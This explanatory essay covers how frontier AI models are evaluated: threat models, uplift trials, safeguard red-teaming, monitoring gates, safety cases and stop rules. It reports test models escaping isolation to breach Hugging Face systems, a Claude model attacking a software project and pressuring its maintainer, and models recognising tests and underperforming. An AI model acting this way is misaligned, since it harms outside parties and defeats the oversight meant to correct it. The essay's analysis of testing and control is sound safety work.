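A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they could already do and how an AI might help them. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who could get significant help with a known weapon. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to develop a novel weapon. An AI model crosses this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

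The threat model also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. In an example for its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed date keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed over successive models, as small losses could with GOV.UK Chat.

The threat model divides an attack into stages, because knowledge alone doesn't produce a weapon. If someone had to complete five independent stages with a 50% chance at each, their overall chance of success would be about 3%. Raising the chance at one stage to 90% would increase the overall chance to only about 6%, while raising it to 70% at all five would increase the overall chance to about 17%. Testers therefore need to know how many stages the AI model helps with, and whether it helps with the hardest one.

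#### Automated tests

Automated tests consist of simulated tasks or questions with known answers. They take few resources to repeat, so developers can run them on many versions of a model during training. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier.

These tests measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A low score can help to rule out a capability if the testers drew out the model's full ability. A high score is a reason to examine the model more closely, but it doesn't show that the model could guide a person through the work, because the person might misunderstand the instructions or lack the practical skill. Once models score near the maximum, the tests can no longer help to rule out the capability, and the company has to use slower methods or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

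#### Expert red teaming

Experts can hold long conversations with the model and judge whether its advice is accurate, complete and hard to find elsewhere. They notice plausible mistakes that an automated grader would miss. But an expert may fill gaps in the advice without noticing, and so overestimate how much it would help a novice. Few people have the necessary knowledge, so these opinions come from a small sample.

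#### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct test is an uplift trial, which measures how much an AI improves what people can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly giving 77 of them access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other 76 access to only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant.

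That is weaker than showing that AI made no difference. A 95% interval for the effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6%. Reliably detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

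Still, the trial is valuable because it tested what people could do with their hands, which high scores on biology questions can't show. It is less clear whether the result carries over to a real attacker, who might have more time, money or help than a volunteer and would certainly have access to newer models by now. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. A developer that releases models every few months can't wait that long each time.

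#### Anthropic's judgements

In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. This is compatible with the trial's results, since the model is more than a year newer than the ones the novices used. A company can also treat a threshold as crossed without proof, as OpenAI does when it can't rule out that a model has crossed it.

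In November, Anthropic judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. That judgement is harder to test because a trial would need teams of highly trained scientists and could not ethically let them complete a weapon. The evidence therefore has to come from parts of the work, expert opinion and safer substitutes.

Anthropic had also revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. The change was sensible, but a finding of "not crossed" in November doesn't mean quite the same as it would have in April. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of the policy, so readers can see what changed.

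#### Testing the safeguards

Once a model has crossed the lower threshold, the main question is whether the safeguards can stop people from misusing its abilities. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and pays outsiders who find ways past them.

Anthropic also aimed to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious weaknesses as those outsiders do combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September. The comparison is a demanding benchmark for the internal team, but it doesn't count the weaknesses that both searches missed.

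Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often two samples catch the same animals, and testers could use the same idea. If one search found 40 weaknesses, the other found 30, and 20 appeared in both, the estimated total would be

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two searches together found 50, so about ten would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tended to find the same kinds of attack, they would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

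### Would the tests give warning of a sudden jump?

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

Risk could jump between models because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. If a model gives people a 95% chance of success at each of four stages but only a 2% chance at the fifth, their overall chance is 1.6%. If the next model raises the fifth stage to 90%, the overall chance becomes 73%, a 45-fold increase. The average across the five stages rises only from 76% to 94%, so someone tracking the average would see steady progress and miss the jump.

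Reporting each stage separately would reveal that only one obstacle was left. It would not predict when a model would overcome that obstacle.

Anthropic once tried to address this by testing with a buffer, so that its evaluations would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale took a model past a threshold. In 2024 it admitted that its techniques could not predict this confidently, though it considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly. The problem extends beyond biology, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument about misaligned AI.

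Mowshowitz's doubt therefore seems justified. A developer can reduce the danger by testing more often during training and by strengthening safeguards before test results show they are needed. That costs money and blocks some legitimate research, even if the jump never comes.

### From training to staff use to release

Amsterdam could test its welfare model on old applications without affecting anyone. A frontier model with powerful abilities and access to real computers can do damage before release, so the checks have to start during training.

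OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more thorough reviewers. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the model.

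On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model needs to pass a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account:

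| Stage | Use of the model | Checks | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Continuous tests of the isolation; monitoring of all frontier model output | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Ordinary work, with access to company systems | Before entry: tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
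| Release | Use by people and organisations outside the company | Before entry: more safety evaluations, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the strongest models, outside tests | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Before staff use a model, some alignment tests check for specific failures, such as getting around a safety restriction. Others replay records of real programming work, a more natural sample of tasks than a set of deliberately difficult cases. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use.

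The gate before staff use matters because a company's own employees are its first large group of users. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before Astra could go into wider internal use. Staff use then provides evidence for the release decision, much as a pilot would. But employees are not typical users, and few try to misuse the model.

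#### Who decides?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The people who accept the residual risk therefore work for the company that would gain from the release, and most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the decision.

Outside review may reduce this conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces arrangements for four outside organisations to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews of the risk reports and approves the reviewers. Neither company's arrangement seems to let reviewers block a release, a power the FDA has over medical devices.

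A release decision can also depend on more than the results of a single model. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Safety cases

At each gate, someone has to make one decision from many test results. A safety case organises the results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this broad claim into narrower ones, gives the evidence for each and states the assumptions. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part of the argument instead of reading a long list of scores.

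OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. AI developers have no theory equivalent to the well-tested knowledge of metal and fuel that aircraft engineers can usually rely on.

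Anthropic's August risk report has much of this structure. Its argument about misaligned AI rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in all contexts. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

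These lines of evidence reinforce one another less if they could fail for the same reason, because they could then all miss the same problem, as repeated IDx-DR screenings could. A good safety case therefore has to include arguments that each piece of evidence is sound and that the pieces are independent of one another.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review. This review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy. Anthropic's policy warns that when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers need to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

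OpenAI's governance framework also requires the company to record its reasons for accepting a risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If the reasons depend on a model having no internet access, for example, giving it access should trigger new tests.

### Tests that affect people outside them

In July 2026, two cybersecurity evaluations affected outside parties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past their isolation controls and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face.

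The UK AI Security Institute describes the other case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access and the cyber safeguards off when the model acted against a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Both sets of testers had reasons for their choices. A cybersecurity test reveals little about a model's abilities if the model refuses every request, and the result may be misleading if the environment is unrealistic. But reducing refusals and making the environment more realistic also make the test more dangerous.

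*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Developers use capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs, but they need the protection before they have the results. It is safer to plan for the strongest abilities that the evidence allows, then relax the controls if the model proves weaker.

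This changes the test plan. The system description has to cover the test environment, including what the model can reach, which safeguards are off and which outside services the test depends on. The test itself also needs entries in the risk register. For an invented cybersecurity evaluation, these might be:

| Hazard of the test | Control | Stop rule | Responsible person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
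| The model affects an outside organisation | An isolated network, checked by people who did not build it | Any unplanned outside contact stops every run | Head of security |
| Monitoring fails during the test | A separate backup monitor | Both monitors must be working, or the test stops | Duty engineer |
| Someone misuses the version without safeguards | Access for named testers only | Any unexplained use suspends access | Evaluation lead |
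| Staff delay a stop to save an expensive run | Authority to stop without a manager's approval | An unresolved alert stops the run after a fixed time | Safety officer outside the project team |

The plan should also specify who will notify affected third parties and how quickly. Lehane argues that the law should require companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security during testing.

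A rule for stopping work needs its own test. In August, OpenAI announced that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff far exceeded the limit.

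OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if internet access is detected during research. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because most of the September delay came after a person had started looking at the alert. A rehearsal should therefore time the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble to the stop.

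### Models that recognise a test

Realistic test environments also matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It could avoid bad behaviour that it would show in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Either way, the developer would get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to live use. IDx-DR couldn't change its behaviour in this way because it had no way to tell trial patients from others.

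Developers take seriously the possibility that models recognise tests and underperform on them. Even in OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control, a model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. Suppose a model behaves well in all of n tests but recognises a share w of them. Only the other tests show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is

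3 / (n × (1 − w))

If a model passes 300 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in live use is 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 tests count and the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no statistical bound, however many the developer runs.

In practice nobody knows w. Testers can count how often a model says it is in a test, but the model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so by mistake. The tests the model fails to recognise may also be unusual in other ways.

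When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from its July test, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also identified the scenario as a test more often. The improvement could come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both, and the attack rate alone doesn't show which.

Bad behaviour in tests should also not always be attributed to a model's belief that the situation is simulated. In some replays, the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. The model may not have believed this, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as harmless play in what the model took for a simulation.

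Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, as OpenAI does before its staff start using a model. They can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with what monitors find in live use. The comparison with live use is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise a test, but it comes after people have started to rely on the model. It also needs monitors that can detect the misbehaviour, since a model that can hide its intentions in a test might also hide them from a monitor.
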